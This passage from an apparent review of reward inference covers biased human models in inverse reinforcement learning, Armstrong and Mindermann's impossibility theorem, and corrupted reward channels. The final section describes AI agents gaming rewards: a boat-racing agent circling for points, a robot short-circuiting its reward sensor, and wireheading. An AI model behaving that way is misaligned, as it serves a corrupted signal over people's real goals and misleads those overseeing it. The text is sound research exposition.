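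The practical benefit was smaller with a second inference method, which returned a single estimate of the reward. Chan and colleagues measured how well a car would drive if it optimised this estimate, scoring optimal driving as 1 and driving straight on at constant speed as 0. The scores for the three horizons were 0.939, 0.981 and 0.856, so even the estimate from the least informative driver led to fairly good driving.

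### When the robot assumes the wrong bias

The gains above require a correct human model. Chan and colleagues also tested a robot that assumed Boltzmann noise with β = 10 regardless of the human's actual bias. It did far worse than the robot with the correct model in both the random problems and the driving task. The loss from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between biases, and inference with the wrong model could leave the robot worse off than keeping its prior.

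This can happen because log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. If 64 candidate rewards are equally likely, a robot that learns nothing has a log loss of ln 64 = 4.16. One that updates until it gives the true reward a probability of 0.1% has a log loss of 6.91. On the icy grid, a human who looked at most 4 steps ahead went to the nearer reward because the further one was more than 4 steps away. The Boltzmann robot assumed the human had considered both, and concluded that the nearer reward could not be much smaller than the further one.

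An approximate model of the bias was often enough to prevent most of this damage. In many cases, a robot that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than the Boltzmann robot. Chan and colleagues also tested robots that assumed the wrong form of myopia. When the human planned a fixed number of steps ahead and the robot assumed a low discount factor, or the reverse, the robot again inferred the reward better than the Boltzmann robot did.

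However, the noise model in these tests had a fixed beta, and fitting beta to the person, as Ghosal and colleagues did, might have narrowed the gap. Log loss can also overstate the practical damage, because a robot can put a low probability on the true reward and still behave well if the rewards it favours lead to nearly the same actions. There are separate general bounds on how far a wrong human model can lower the reward actually obtained.

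All of these humans were simulated, and each had one type of irrationality at a time. Chan and colleagues explain that they could not have assigned a bias to a real participant. Real people are likely to be short-sighted, optimistic and averse to losses at once, and a robot that is given the right type for each simulated human does not have to work out that mixture.

### False beliefs about what actions do

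A person may also act badly because they misunderstand how things work. Someone who underestimates how far a car slides on ice will brake too late, however much they want to stop. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, modelled people whose actions are nearly optimal for the world as they imagine it. They kept the softened planner of maximum causal entropy and changed one term:

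Q(s, a) = E[r + γV(s′)], with s′ drawn from the person's own beliefs

In the standard model, the next state s′ follows the true transition probabilities. Reddy and colleagues instead searched for the beliefs about those probabilities that made the person's observed actions most likely, while requiring the Q-values to satisfy this equation.

Reddy and colleagues did this in two stages. The person first performed tasks whose rewards the robot already knew, so only the beliefs were unknown. The robot then held the beliefs fixed and inferred the reward in new tasks. Even with known rewards, a single task was not enough, because if a person is trying to reach one target, a belief that every action leads straight to it explains anything they do. The researchers therefore used several tasks with different goals, so that no belief of this kind could explain the person's behaviour in all of them.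 They also tried restricting the beliefs to outcomes that some action could really produce.

In a simulated grid world, the standard method failed to learn the reward from people with false beliefs, and the two-stage method recovered it accurately. A method that estimated the reward and the beliefs at the same time did better than acting at random but much worse than the two-stage method. The two-stage method did better because it was given some rewards in advance, and this requirement is the same practical drawback that calibrating beta has.

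Reddy and colleagues then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. From their unassisted play, the method inferred that they acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. For each command, an assistant used this inference to work out where the player expected the craft to go, then chose the thruster that would actually take it there. With its help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement that the craft carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

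This is better evidence than a simulation would give that people hold false beliefs of this kind and that a robot can correct for them. But it doesn't test reward inference, because the method learned the beliefs from games with a known objective, and the assistant only had to infer where the player wanted to go next.

### Attitudes to risk

A robot that maximises expected reward may also misread a cautious person. Suppose a manoeuvre carries a 1% chance of a collision with a penalty of 100, so the expected penalty is 1. If the driver accepts a delay with a penalty of 15 to avoid that risk, a robot that assumes the driver is risk-neutral must infer that the collision's penalty is at least 1,500.

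In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) let the robot infer both the person's costs and their attitude to risk. The attitudes their model covers include conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst share of outcomes. Suppose a driver judges the manoeuvre by its worst 5% of outcomes, and one fifth of those are collisions with a cost of 100. The average cost is then 20, so accepting the delay of 15 is consistent with a collision cost of 100.

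Their model belongs to a family called coherent risk measures. For any attitude ρ in this family, the perceived cost of an uncertain outcome Z is

ρ(Z) = max over q in Q of E_q[Z]

Q is a set of probability distributions, and the person acts as if the worst of them were true. If Q contains only the real distribution, the person is neutral towards risk. A larger set can also represent a dislike of unknown odds. Singh and colleagues illustrate this dislike with a classic experiment on two urns. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 in an unknown mixture. People prefer to draw from the first urn whether red or black wins a prize. If the person has one fixed estimate of the mixture, no values for winning and losing can explain both choices, so a robot that could adjust only the reward would have to get one of them wrong.

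Ten people played a driving game in which they followed an erratic car as closely as they dared. Given about a minute of driving data from each person, a risk-sensitive model predicted their behaviour more accurately than a model that assumed they were risk-neutral, especially when a collision was possible.

Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tested what happens to the inferred reward. Simulated users compared the actions of a robot moving among pedestrians. Some users followed expected utility. Others followed cumulative prospect theory, which gives losses more weight than gains and exaggerates small probabilities by replacing p with

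w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

Here γ is the strength of the distortion, not a discount factor. When γ is 0.61, one of the values Tung and colleagues used, a 1% chance is weighted as if it were 8%.

When the users followed prospect theory, a learner that fitted both the reward and the distortions had clearly lower regret than one that assumed expected utility. The expected-utility learner's regret stayed higher as the data grew, which fits the explanation that it was attributing the users' caution to their reward function. When the users followed expected utility, the expected-utility learner did better because it had fewer parameters to estimate. Tung and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and have not yet tested the method on people.

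Caution is harder to classify as a bias than giving in to temptation. A person who smokes while wishing to quit would agree that smoking is a mistake, but a careful driver may endorse their own caution. Tung and colleagues measured regret against the action the simulated user would have chosen, which treats the user's attitude to risk as correct. A robot that treated the same attitude as a bias would take risks for the user that the user would refuse. The user's choices are the same in either case, so the designer has to decide which parts of the human model describe errors and which describe what the person wants.

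### Limited attention and foresight

Recent models derive several biases from one cause, people's limited capacity to think ahead. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that connects this field with economics, describes one version in which it takes effort to gather each piece of information about a situation. A person may then overlook something because checking was not worth the effort.

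*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who plans using only some of the objects on the road. The driver is more likely to pick a set of objects if it leads to a good plan, if it is small, and if it suits the driver's habits of attention. One simulated driver, for example, tended to ignore ice. The robot knows the reward and infers these habits.

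Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain this driver's behaviour by adjusting the reward. They allowed a bonus for driving on ice and fitted the noise level and discount factor as well, but the model still failed to reproduce the behaviour. The real driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the fitted driver mostly crossed the first, behaved more erratically and sometimes missed the goal. Unlike in the lunch example, the robot could have detected its mistake from the poor fit.

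The most dangerous habits were the hardest to detect. Across 1,000 simulated drivers, the method recovered a tendency to ignore traffic cones or ice well, but was less accurate for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers usually attended to the cars whatever their habits were, so their behaviour showed little evidence of the habit. The method also recovered habits of attention in traffic scenes recorded on real roads, but the drivers in that test were also simulated.

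Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway. Their method learns one reward and several policies that pursue it, each of which explicitly counts rewards over a different number of steps. Another component mixes the policies according to the situation, which allows for a person looking further ahead in some situations than in others.

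The method predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions correctly in situations kept out of training, compared with 54.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. For the drivers, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. Imitating the actions directly, without inferring a reward, was more accurate still, at 68.9% for pedestrians and 79.4% for drivers. Any advantage of the bias model over imitation would therefore have to come from the reward it infers, which could guide a robot in new situations if it is accurate enough.

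Kim and colleagues' results give little sign that the new method infers a better reward. The average correlation between its rewards and those from the standard method was about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, only slightly lower than the correlation between two runs of the new method, at about 0.80 and 0.87. Modelling foresight changed the predicted behaviour a good deal but barely changed the inferred reward. Kim and colleagues did not compare either reward with what the participants were trying to achieve.

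A robot can also estimate a person's limits while working with them. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026), the robot prepares a set of candidate human policies in advance. In the simplest, the person ignores the robot, and in later ones the person responds to it with more steps of reasoning. As the two control a machine together, the robot compares each candidate's predictions with what happens, gives recent evidence more weight, and plans its help around the resulting probabilities. This improved task performance in simulation, although the robot knew the shared objective from the start. The paper notes that the method can't identify behaviour outside its set of candidates. When it meets such behaviour, the robot can only divide probability among the candidates it has.

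## Learning the bias from data, and the theorem that stands in the way

No list of biases is complete. Armstrong and Mindermann put the number of specific human biases in the hundreds. Assuming the wrong bias can also do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. The student has underestimated the work, as people often do. A robot that attributes the same behaviour to impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

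Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate the planner from the reward. This is an obstacle to dropping the list and letting the robot learn the planner from data. The robot would fit a flexible function from rewards to behaviour, with whatever biases the data contain, and infer the reward at the same time.

### One policy, five explanations

Their robot already knows how the environment works and what the human's policy π is, including what the human would do in situations that have never come up, so further observation would add nothing. It only has to split the policy into a planner p and a reward function R. A pair (p, R) fits the human if the planner turns the reward into the human's policy, so that p(R) = π.

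Every reward function belongs to some planner-reward pair that fits the human's policy π, because it can be paired with a planner p that returns π whatever reward it receives.

Suppose a person eats a doughnut whenever one is in front of them, but chooses salad when ordering a week ahead. At least five pairs of planner and reward function fit this policy.

| Planner | Reward | What a robot maximising this reward would serve |
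|---|---|---|
| Gives in to temptation at close range | Salad 1, doughnut 0 | Always salad |
| Rational | 1 for whatever the person chooses in each situation, 0 otherwise | Whatever the person would have chosen |
| Anti-rational (picks the worst option) | −1 for whatever the person chooses in each situation, 0 otherwise | The opposite of what the person would have chosen |
| Indifferent (behaves the same whatever the reward) | 0 for everything | Anything |
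| Does the opposite of a tempted planner | Salad −1, doughnut 0 | Always a doughnut |

All five pairs of planner and reward predict every choice correctly. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because each planner already accounts for what they do everywhere. But the person would fare very differently depending on which of the rewards the robot pursued. Armstrong and Mindermann add, from a no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards, that whatever the robot does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward that fits the person's behaviour.

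### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Some of these explanations look contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that telling a robot to prefer simple ones does not solve the problem. The same preference does get around most other impossibility results of this kind.

They measured the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity and written K. Take any pair that fits. A short program can apply the planner to the reward to recover the policy, and then build the rational, anti-rational or indifferent pair from that policy. Each of these three "degenerate" pairs therefore satisfies

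K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is roughly the length of the conversion program. The inequality holds for every pair that fits, including the simplest, so the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest explanation there is.

The temptation explanation is probably longer, since it must specify the temptation's strength at each distance. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. If this explanation needs 20 bits more than a degenerate pair, the robot starts with odds of about a million to one against it. Both explanations predict the same choices, so no observation will change those odds.

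Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so an explanation and its reversed version are about equally simple. If the robot considers only R and −R and gives them equal probability, the average reward of every outcome is zero, and a robot that maximises average reward has no reason to prefer one action to another.

These results are proved, but Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that a reasonable explanation of a real person is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", which would probably solve the problem already. They argue that a full account of someone's biases would contain a great deal of detail, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price a person is willing to pay, and why the shift seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine.

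Much of this detail isn't in the policy, because people disagree about what counts as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. The conjecture seems plausible, but the difficulty doesn't depend on it, because even if the reasonable explanation were the simplest, its mirror image would be nearly as simple.

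The result also depends on the programming language. Someone who already knew the right explanation could design a language that expresses it in a single character. The proofs cover languages that can express the conversions briefly, as most ordinary ones can. Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. If running time counts as well as length, the indifferent pair is still among the simplest. A rule that the planner and reward must be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that treats the person as indifferent in some situations and rational in the rest.

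### Better predictions don't identify mistakes

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already made an informal version of the argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). In his "easy" problem, the robot has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what the human would do after any sequence of observations, and it has to find a reasonable approximation to what the human wants. Christiano considered even this problem wide open.

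Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate. But a perfectly accurate model of a human would only let the robot imitate that human. To do better, the robot has to leave out the human's mistakes, which it identifies using a model of error. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". Predictive accuracy doesn't help in choosing this model, because two models can predict the same actions but classify different ones as mistakes.

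He doubted that studying the brain would settle the matter. Evolution shaped human decision-making, so the most principled answer to what the brain optimises may be reproductive success, which is not the goal designers want a helpful robot to learn. He accepted that simple error models work in narrow tasks where people are nearly rational, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work in tasks like designing a city or running a company, where the robot would have to improve on human judgement.

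### Normative assumptions

The theorem applies to people as well, yet they judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they could not have learned from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and they let the robot choose among explanations that fit equally well.

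What people say about themselves doesn't remove the need for such assumptions. If someone eats a doughnut and then says "I wish I hadn't eaten that", the remark is also behaviour, and an anti-rational planner fits it as easily as it fits the eating. To learn from the remark, the robot has to make the sensible assumption that people usually mean what they say.

The human models in the previous two sections are normative assumptions too, and strong ones. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out how much one of them achieves. If the human follows the softened optimal planner of maximum causal entropy, and the robot knows the discount factor and how the environment works, then the policy determines the reward up to changes of the form

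r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

Φ can be any bounded function of the state. Such a change moves reward between successive states without affecting which action is best. Fixing the planner therefore narrows the possible reward functions from all of them to a family for which the same behaviour is optimal in that environment.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that its method still returns a single, well-defined reward when people do not choose as the model assumes, but that this need not be the reward they have. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* works out which wrong models of human choice still lead to the right behaviour.

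Armstrong and Mindermann hoped for weaker assumptions that would let a robot learn mostly from data. One of their ideas is to observe how a person reaches a decision as well as the decision itself. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and believe she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe she has the worse one. If a robot could see that she estimated her chances from the cards, it would have reason to think she wants the money. However, it would need to know which processes in her brain represent cards and which represent Bob, and deciding that requires further assumptions.

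### Learning a planner with a neural network

Shah and colleagues tested whether a robot could learn the human's planner, given a few modest assumptions. They first assumed that the human plans in the same way in similar environments, which lets the robot pool what it learns from many tasks, each with its own reward. But people may have different habits for different kinds of task, and the assumption doesn't rule out the possibility that the human consistently minimises the negative of the true reward.

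They therefore added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the robot knows the human's reward in some of the tasks. In the other, it knows none of the rewards but assumes that the human is close to optimal.

They represented the planner with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the repeated updates of a standard planning algorithm. The network takes a map of the environment and a reward function, and returns the probability of each action in each state. It is differentiable, so the robot can calculate how a small change to any weight or reward would affect the fit to the human's behaviour. When the rewards are known, the robot can learn the planner by adjusting the weights. It can also keep the weights fixed and adjust the reward to infer what the human wants.

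When the robot knows the rewards for some tasks, it first trains the network on those tasks. It then freezes the network and searches for the rewards that make the network reproduce the human's behaviour in the remaining tasks.

When no rewards are known, the algorithm first generates random tasks, solves them optimally, and trains its network to copy the solutions. It then uses this near-optimal network to make a first estimate of the human's rewards. Finally, it adjusts the network and the reward estimates together to fit the human's behaviour. The algorithm uses the assumption that the human is close to optimal only to set the initial network and reward estimates.

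The tests used random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a positive or negative reward and moves sometimes went sideways. The six kinds of simulated human were an optimal planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic planner, an overconfident planner that exaggerated the chance of the most likely outcome, and an underconfident planner that understated it. Each was tested with and without Boltzmann noise, for twelve variants in total. The robot saw 8,000 policies from each variant. In the version with known rewards, it knew the rewards for 7,000 of these policies and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000.

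Shah and colleagues then planned optimally for each inferred reward and measured the true reward earned as a percentage of the maximum. For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate either an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational human and used it to infer rewards. They also tried an exact planner, a softened version of the standard algorithm with no learned parts. The averages below come from their results for the individual humans.

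| Robot's human model | Six humans without noise | Six humans with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes an optimal human | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes a Boltzmann-rational human | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learns the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learns the planner from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner, nothing learned | 96% | 48% | 72% |

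Among the networks, learning the planner was better on average than assuming one. The largest gains came with the noisy hyperbolic discounters. With the naive discounter, the robot that learned from known rewards earned 98.5% of the maximum, while the robot that assumed Boltzmann rationality earned 77.3% and the one that assumed optimality earned 52.8%.

For the humans without noise, learning the planner gave no advantage over assuming the human was optimal, although five of the six were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that the task was forgiving. If a human eventually reaches the best square, a robot that assumes optimality will identify that square and can earn nearly the maximum reward by going there and staying.

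The exact planner did better than any network for these six humans. When the human was optimal, the exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum, while the learned planners earned between 86% and 89%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from replacing an exact planner with an approximate network was much larger than the gain from learning the bias. They recommended a middle ground that combines data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

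That conclusion holds for the humans without noise, but with noisy humans the exact planner earned only about half the maximum, far less than the learned planners, because it assumed less noise than there was. The experiments did not include an exact planner with the right noise level, which would have been a fairer comparison.

In another test, which illustrates the theorem, they trained the network and the rewards together from a random start, without first making the network near-optimal. For the optimal human, this version predicted 72% of actions correctly when the walls moved to new places, compared with 62% and 64% for the two main versions. Yet planning with its inferred rewards earned less than 3% of the maximum. The planner and reward predicted behaviour well together, but the reward on its own was nearly useless, which demonstrates Christiano's point about accuracy in a small grid.

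### Learning the reward directly from labelled behaviour

If the robot has examples of behaviour with known rewards, it may not need a planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. They treat an action as an indication of what the person wants, even if it isn't an attempt to achieve it, as when someone points at a cup to ask for it.

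In the lunch example, suppose the training data include many people who eat a doughnut at seven lunches in ten. According to the labels, 80% of them value the salad at 1 and the doughnut at 0, and the other 20% have the opposite values. For a new person with the same habit, the network predicts the average, 0.8 for the salad and 0.2 for the doughnut, so the robot serves salad without needing a theory of temptation. It will be wrong about one such person in five, which is the best anyone could do from the lunches alone.

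In the general method, one network turns a set of recorded behaviours T into a summary f(T), and another, g, predicts the reward of any state s from that summary. Training minimises the average of

(g(s, f(T)) − R(s))²

over many tasks and states. The labelled states don't have to be ones the person visited. They should cover the states that the robot may later reach.

Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, with enough training tasks, the method does as well as the available behaviour allows. The prediction that minimises squared error is the average reward given the behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir had shown that a robot uncertain about the reward does best by maximising this average, and Schwarzer and colleagues extended the result to continuous states. Small prediction errors are tolerable because the robot loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) in value if the predicted reward is never off by more than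 δ. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.2.

The proof assumes that the reward is continuous, that the network can represent the average reward, that training finds the best possible fit, and that the labelled states cover the whole state space. It also requires the new person's behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training data. In the lunch example, if the robot moves to a town where most people who eat that many doughnuts really prefer them, it will keep serving salad.

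Schwarzer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point or pick up and place an object. The training set contained 1,280 tasks, usually with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states each. They scored the arm by how close it got to the goal, where 1 means reaching it and 0 means getting no closer than at the start.

In one pick-and-place test, the demonstrations were gestures that moved towards the goal without touching the object. The method scored 0.82, and a robot trained on the true reward scored 0.90. Three standard imitation methods scored zero or below. In a harder version of the reaching task, the demonstrator drew a circle around the mirror image of the goal. The method scored 0.93 and the robot trained on the true reward scored 0.96, while the imitation methods ended up further from the goal than they began.

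The mirrored demonstrations resemble the anti-rational planner. A robot couldn't tell from behaviour alone that the demonstrator meant the opposite point. Once examples with known goals reveal the reversal, the demonstrations are as informative as correct ones. Random errors did more lasting damage because they destroy information that no training can restore.

The method also did well on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. Using 5,000 policies with known rewards for training and 2,000 for checking, it came close to the maximum for every kind of simulated human. It matched or beat their version with known rewards in every case. The large loss they reported therefore came from learning a planner and then working backwards through it, not from learning from data in general. In this comparison, the robot had each human's complete policy, which it would never have for a real person.

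The method needs many labels. With 80 training tasks and 100 labelled states in each, it scored 0.50 on the harder reaching task and 0.02 on the corresponding pick-and-place task. The pick-and-place reward jumps when the object arrives, which breaks the continuity assumption, and it was hard to learn. When the labelled states left gaps, the robot sometimes found places where the predicted reward was too high and went there instead of doing the task.

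For this reason, small errors in a learned reward can matter a great deal. On the same pick-and-place task, a variant that predicted the goal's position instead of the reward scored 0.76 with 80 training tasks, while the reward version scored 0.50 even with 10,000 labelled states per task. The variant avoids errors in the reward, but someone must know in advance that what the person wants can be described as a position.

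### Where the labels would come from

In all these experiments, the simulator supplied the true rewards, but no such record exists for a real person. Schwarzer and colleagues list sparse ratings, stated preferences and facial expressions as possible sources, and describe learning from them as an open problem.

Researchers can assign people a goal, as Ghosal et al. and Reddy et al. did for calibration, but participants may also want to finish early or avoid effort. Assigned goals are also unlikely to reveal how people handle temptation, because people don't crave experimental targets such as coloured squares on a screen.

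Asking people what they want would cover a wider range of goals, but their answers are also biased. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the order of questions can change how people describe their values, and that people are only partly aware of their own biases. A network trained on such labels would learn to reproduce the labellers' judgements, such as the view that eating a doughnut is always a lapse.

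People also change with practice, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that earlier work on learning a person's suboptimality assumes a fixed policy. A method trained on beginners would misinterpret the same people's behaviour once they had practised, unless the training data also covered them as they improved.

### Language models as models of human choice

Language models offer a much larger source of data on how people decide. *Centaur* (2024) fine-tunes an existing language model on written records of 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. The resulting model predicted the choices of participants outside the training data better than existing cognitive models in almost every experiment. It also predicted well when the experimenters changed the story or structure of a task, and in some entirely new kinds of task.

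A model like Centaur could in principle replace a hand-written list of biases when a robot predicts what a person will do. But it predicts choices, so it approximates the lookup table in Christiano's easy problem. The theorem assumes the robot already has a perfect version of that table, so even if Centaur predicted every choice correctly, the robot still couldn't separate the planner from the reward.

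According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), the model's developers make the stronger claim that its success in reproducing behaviour is a sign that it shares mechanisms with human thought. If it did, someone might examine those mechanisms as Armstrong and Mindermann imagined examining Alice's. But very different processes can produce the same choices, so a match in behaviour is weak evidence for a match in mechanism, much as it is weak evidence about rewards.

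The experimental data may be more useful than the model. In a bandit game, where a player chooses repeatedly between options with uncertain payoffs, the experimenter sets the payoffs, so the records come close to behaviour with known rewards, subject to the same doubts about assigned goals. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes how researchers have also used Centaur to improve simpler models, by revising an interpretable model of a task until it predicts nearly as well as Centaur. This could reveal biases that nobody had thought to list, but someone would still have to decide whether each regularity is an error or a preference.

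### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a person's reward can't be inferred from their behaviour without some assumption about human rationality. More data, more computing power and a general preference for simplicity don't remove the need for that assumption. As Armstrong and Mindermann say, this doesn't make inferring rewards hopeless. They allow every conceivable planner, including anti-rational ones, and nobody seriously believes that people are anti-rational.

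Assuming that people are close to optimal is enough to reject the absurd anti-rational explanation, and it worked in the grids of Shah and colleagues. It helps much less in telling a persistent weakness from a preference. If the tempted eater values salad, seven of their ten lunches are mistakes, but if they value doughnuts, only three are. A robot that prefers near-optimal explanations will therefore infer that they value doughnuts, even if they actually value salad.

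Known rewards can correct this error, because the robot can learn from them how people with given values behave. They are the more promising addition, and Schwarzer and colleagues' results suggest that current networks can use them well. So far the evidence comes from simulated humans whose rewards the researchers wrote themselves. For a real person who eats the doughnut and regrets it, someone has to decide whether the reward label should reflect the choice or the regret.

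## Treating human bias as corrupted reward, whatever its source

Adjusting the noise, listing the biases and learning the planner all require some account of how people go wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) tried to avoid needing one in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They treat any mismatch between the reward a robot observes and the true reward as reward corruption, and ask how well the robot can do if it knows only roughly how much corruption there is.

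"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" gives four examples of corrupted reward with very different causes. An agent trained on a boat-racing game scored more by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets than by finishing the race. A house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, making it show the maximum reward. Another agent takes control of its own reward signal (wireheading). A CIRL robot systematically misinterprets what a human does in a certain state and concludes that the human likes that state far more than they do.

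### True reward, observed reward and the corruption function

A corrupt reward Markov decision process is an ordinary Markov decision process with an extra part, the corruption function C. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, but the robot observes

R̂(s) = C_s(R(s))

C_s returns the true reward in a state without corruption, but in the shower it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The error is the same every time, so the robot can't average it out with repeated visits.

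In the lunch example, the tempted eater's choices indicate the reverse of their true values, so the corruption function turns the doughnut's reward of 0 into a 1 and the salad's reward of 1 into a 0. A faulty camera that confused the two dishes would give the same function.

The robot knows which worlds are possible but not which one it is in. Everitt and colleagues judge a robot by its worst-case regret, the largest regret it would have in any of the possible worlds.

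### Every world has a mirror image

If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem, and Armstrong and Mindermann relied on it for their own bound on regret.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Take a world with true reward R and corruption function C, and define

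R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s) and C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x)

The mirror world reverses which states are good and bad by replacing the true reward R(s) with 1 − R(s). Its observed reward, C⁻_s(1 − R(s)), equals C_s(R(s)), the observed reward in the original world. The robot therefore sees the same things in both worlds and behaves the same way.

Suppose it earns a total true reward of G over t steps in the original world. It then earns t − G in the mirror world. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn in the original. The highest possible total in the mirror world is t − m, so the robot's two regrets are

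M − G in the original world, and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world

The robot's regrets in the two worlds add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy in the original world. Choosing the world in which this gap is largest completes the proof. For example, if the best policy earns 90 and the worst earns 10, the robot loses at least 40 in one of the two worlds.

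The robot in the shower can't solve the problem by baking cakes instead, because the reward for cakes may be corrupt and the reward for showering correct. Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between the observed reward and the true one. They take it as a reason to state precisely how the two are related.

### Why treating the reward as evidence is not enough

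Their own assumption limits how many states are corrupt. It says that designers can guarantee some states are safe, perhaps those in which the robot is back in the laboratory, and that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. They considered limiting the size of the errors instead, but their examples would violate such a limit. The circling boat, for example, receives a high observed reward when the true reward is close to zero.

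The environment is also easy by assumption. The robot can reach every state and stay there, and high rewards are common. For any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

Even so, a robot that maximises the observed reward can do very badly, since it will stay in the shower. A more careful robot would treat the observed reward only as evidence, form a belief about the true reward, and maximise the average true reward under that belief. CIRL robots work this way. Everitt and colleagues proved that, for almost any prior, this robot can suffer the same regret as the simple one, an average per step of

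1 − 1/(number of risky states)

For example, suppose there are ten risky states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two are corrupt. Once the robot has visited them all, it has no more to learn, and it settles in whichever state it believes is best. Suppose this is the state with an observed reward of 1. In one possible world, that state is really worth 0.1, and the state with an observed reward of 0.1 is really worth 1. The robot can't tell that it is in this world, so it stays where it is and loses 0.9 at every step. A different prior might lead it to choose the state with an observed reward of 0.8, but in another possible world that state is worth 0.1.

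This result concerns the worst case. If corruption were rare and affected states at random, a robot that assumed this would usually do well. But Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent in their examples prefers exactly the corrupt states, which would be very unlikely if corruption were random. Temptation could have the same effect, since a robot that looks for whatever people choose most eagerly is likely to find things that tempt them.

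### Learning about one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot observes the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If a corrupt state looks excellent, the robot cannot discover the error by observing other states. Everitt and colleagues therefore studied "decoupled" feedback, in which the robot can learn the reward of one state while in another. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask a human whether standing in the shower has any value.

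R̂_s(s′) is the reward of state s′ as observed from state s, the vantage point. The robot can't always observe every state from every vantage point. The new assumption is that observations from safe vantage points are always correct, and that at most q of the others are corrupt.

The robot can then learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that state from one safe vantage point, or from more than 2q vantage points of any kind. One safe vantage point is enough because observations from it are correct. With more than 2q vantage points, at most q observations are wrong, so the majority give the true reward. If q is 2, for example, five vantage points are enough because at least three must give the true reward.

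The simplest example has two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. If the robot can observe each state's reward only while in that state, and sees 0 in the first and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1). If it can observe both rewards from each state and sees (0, 1) both times, the true rewards must be (0, 1), because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

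When one of the two conditions holds for every state, the robot learns the whole reward function in a finite expected time, and the average regret of the robot that treats rewards as evidence falls to zero. The proof uses a robot that wanders at random, and its upper bound on the time needed is about 2 × 10^15 steps for a five-by-five grid with four actions. A robot that explored sensibly would presumably need far fewer.

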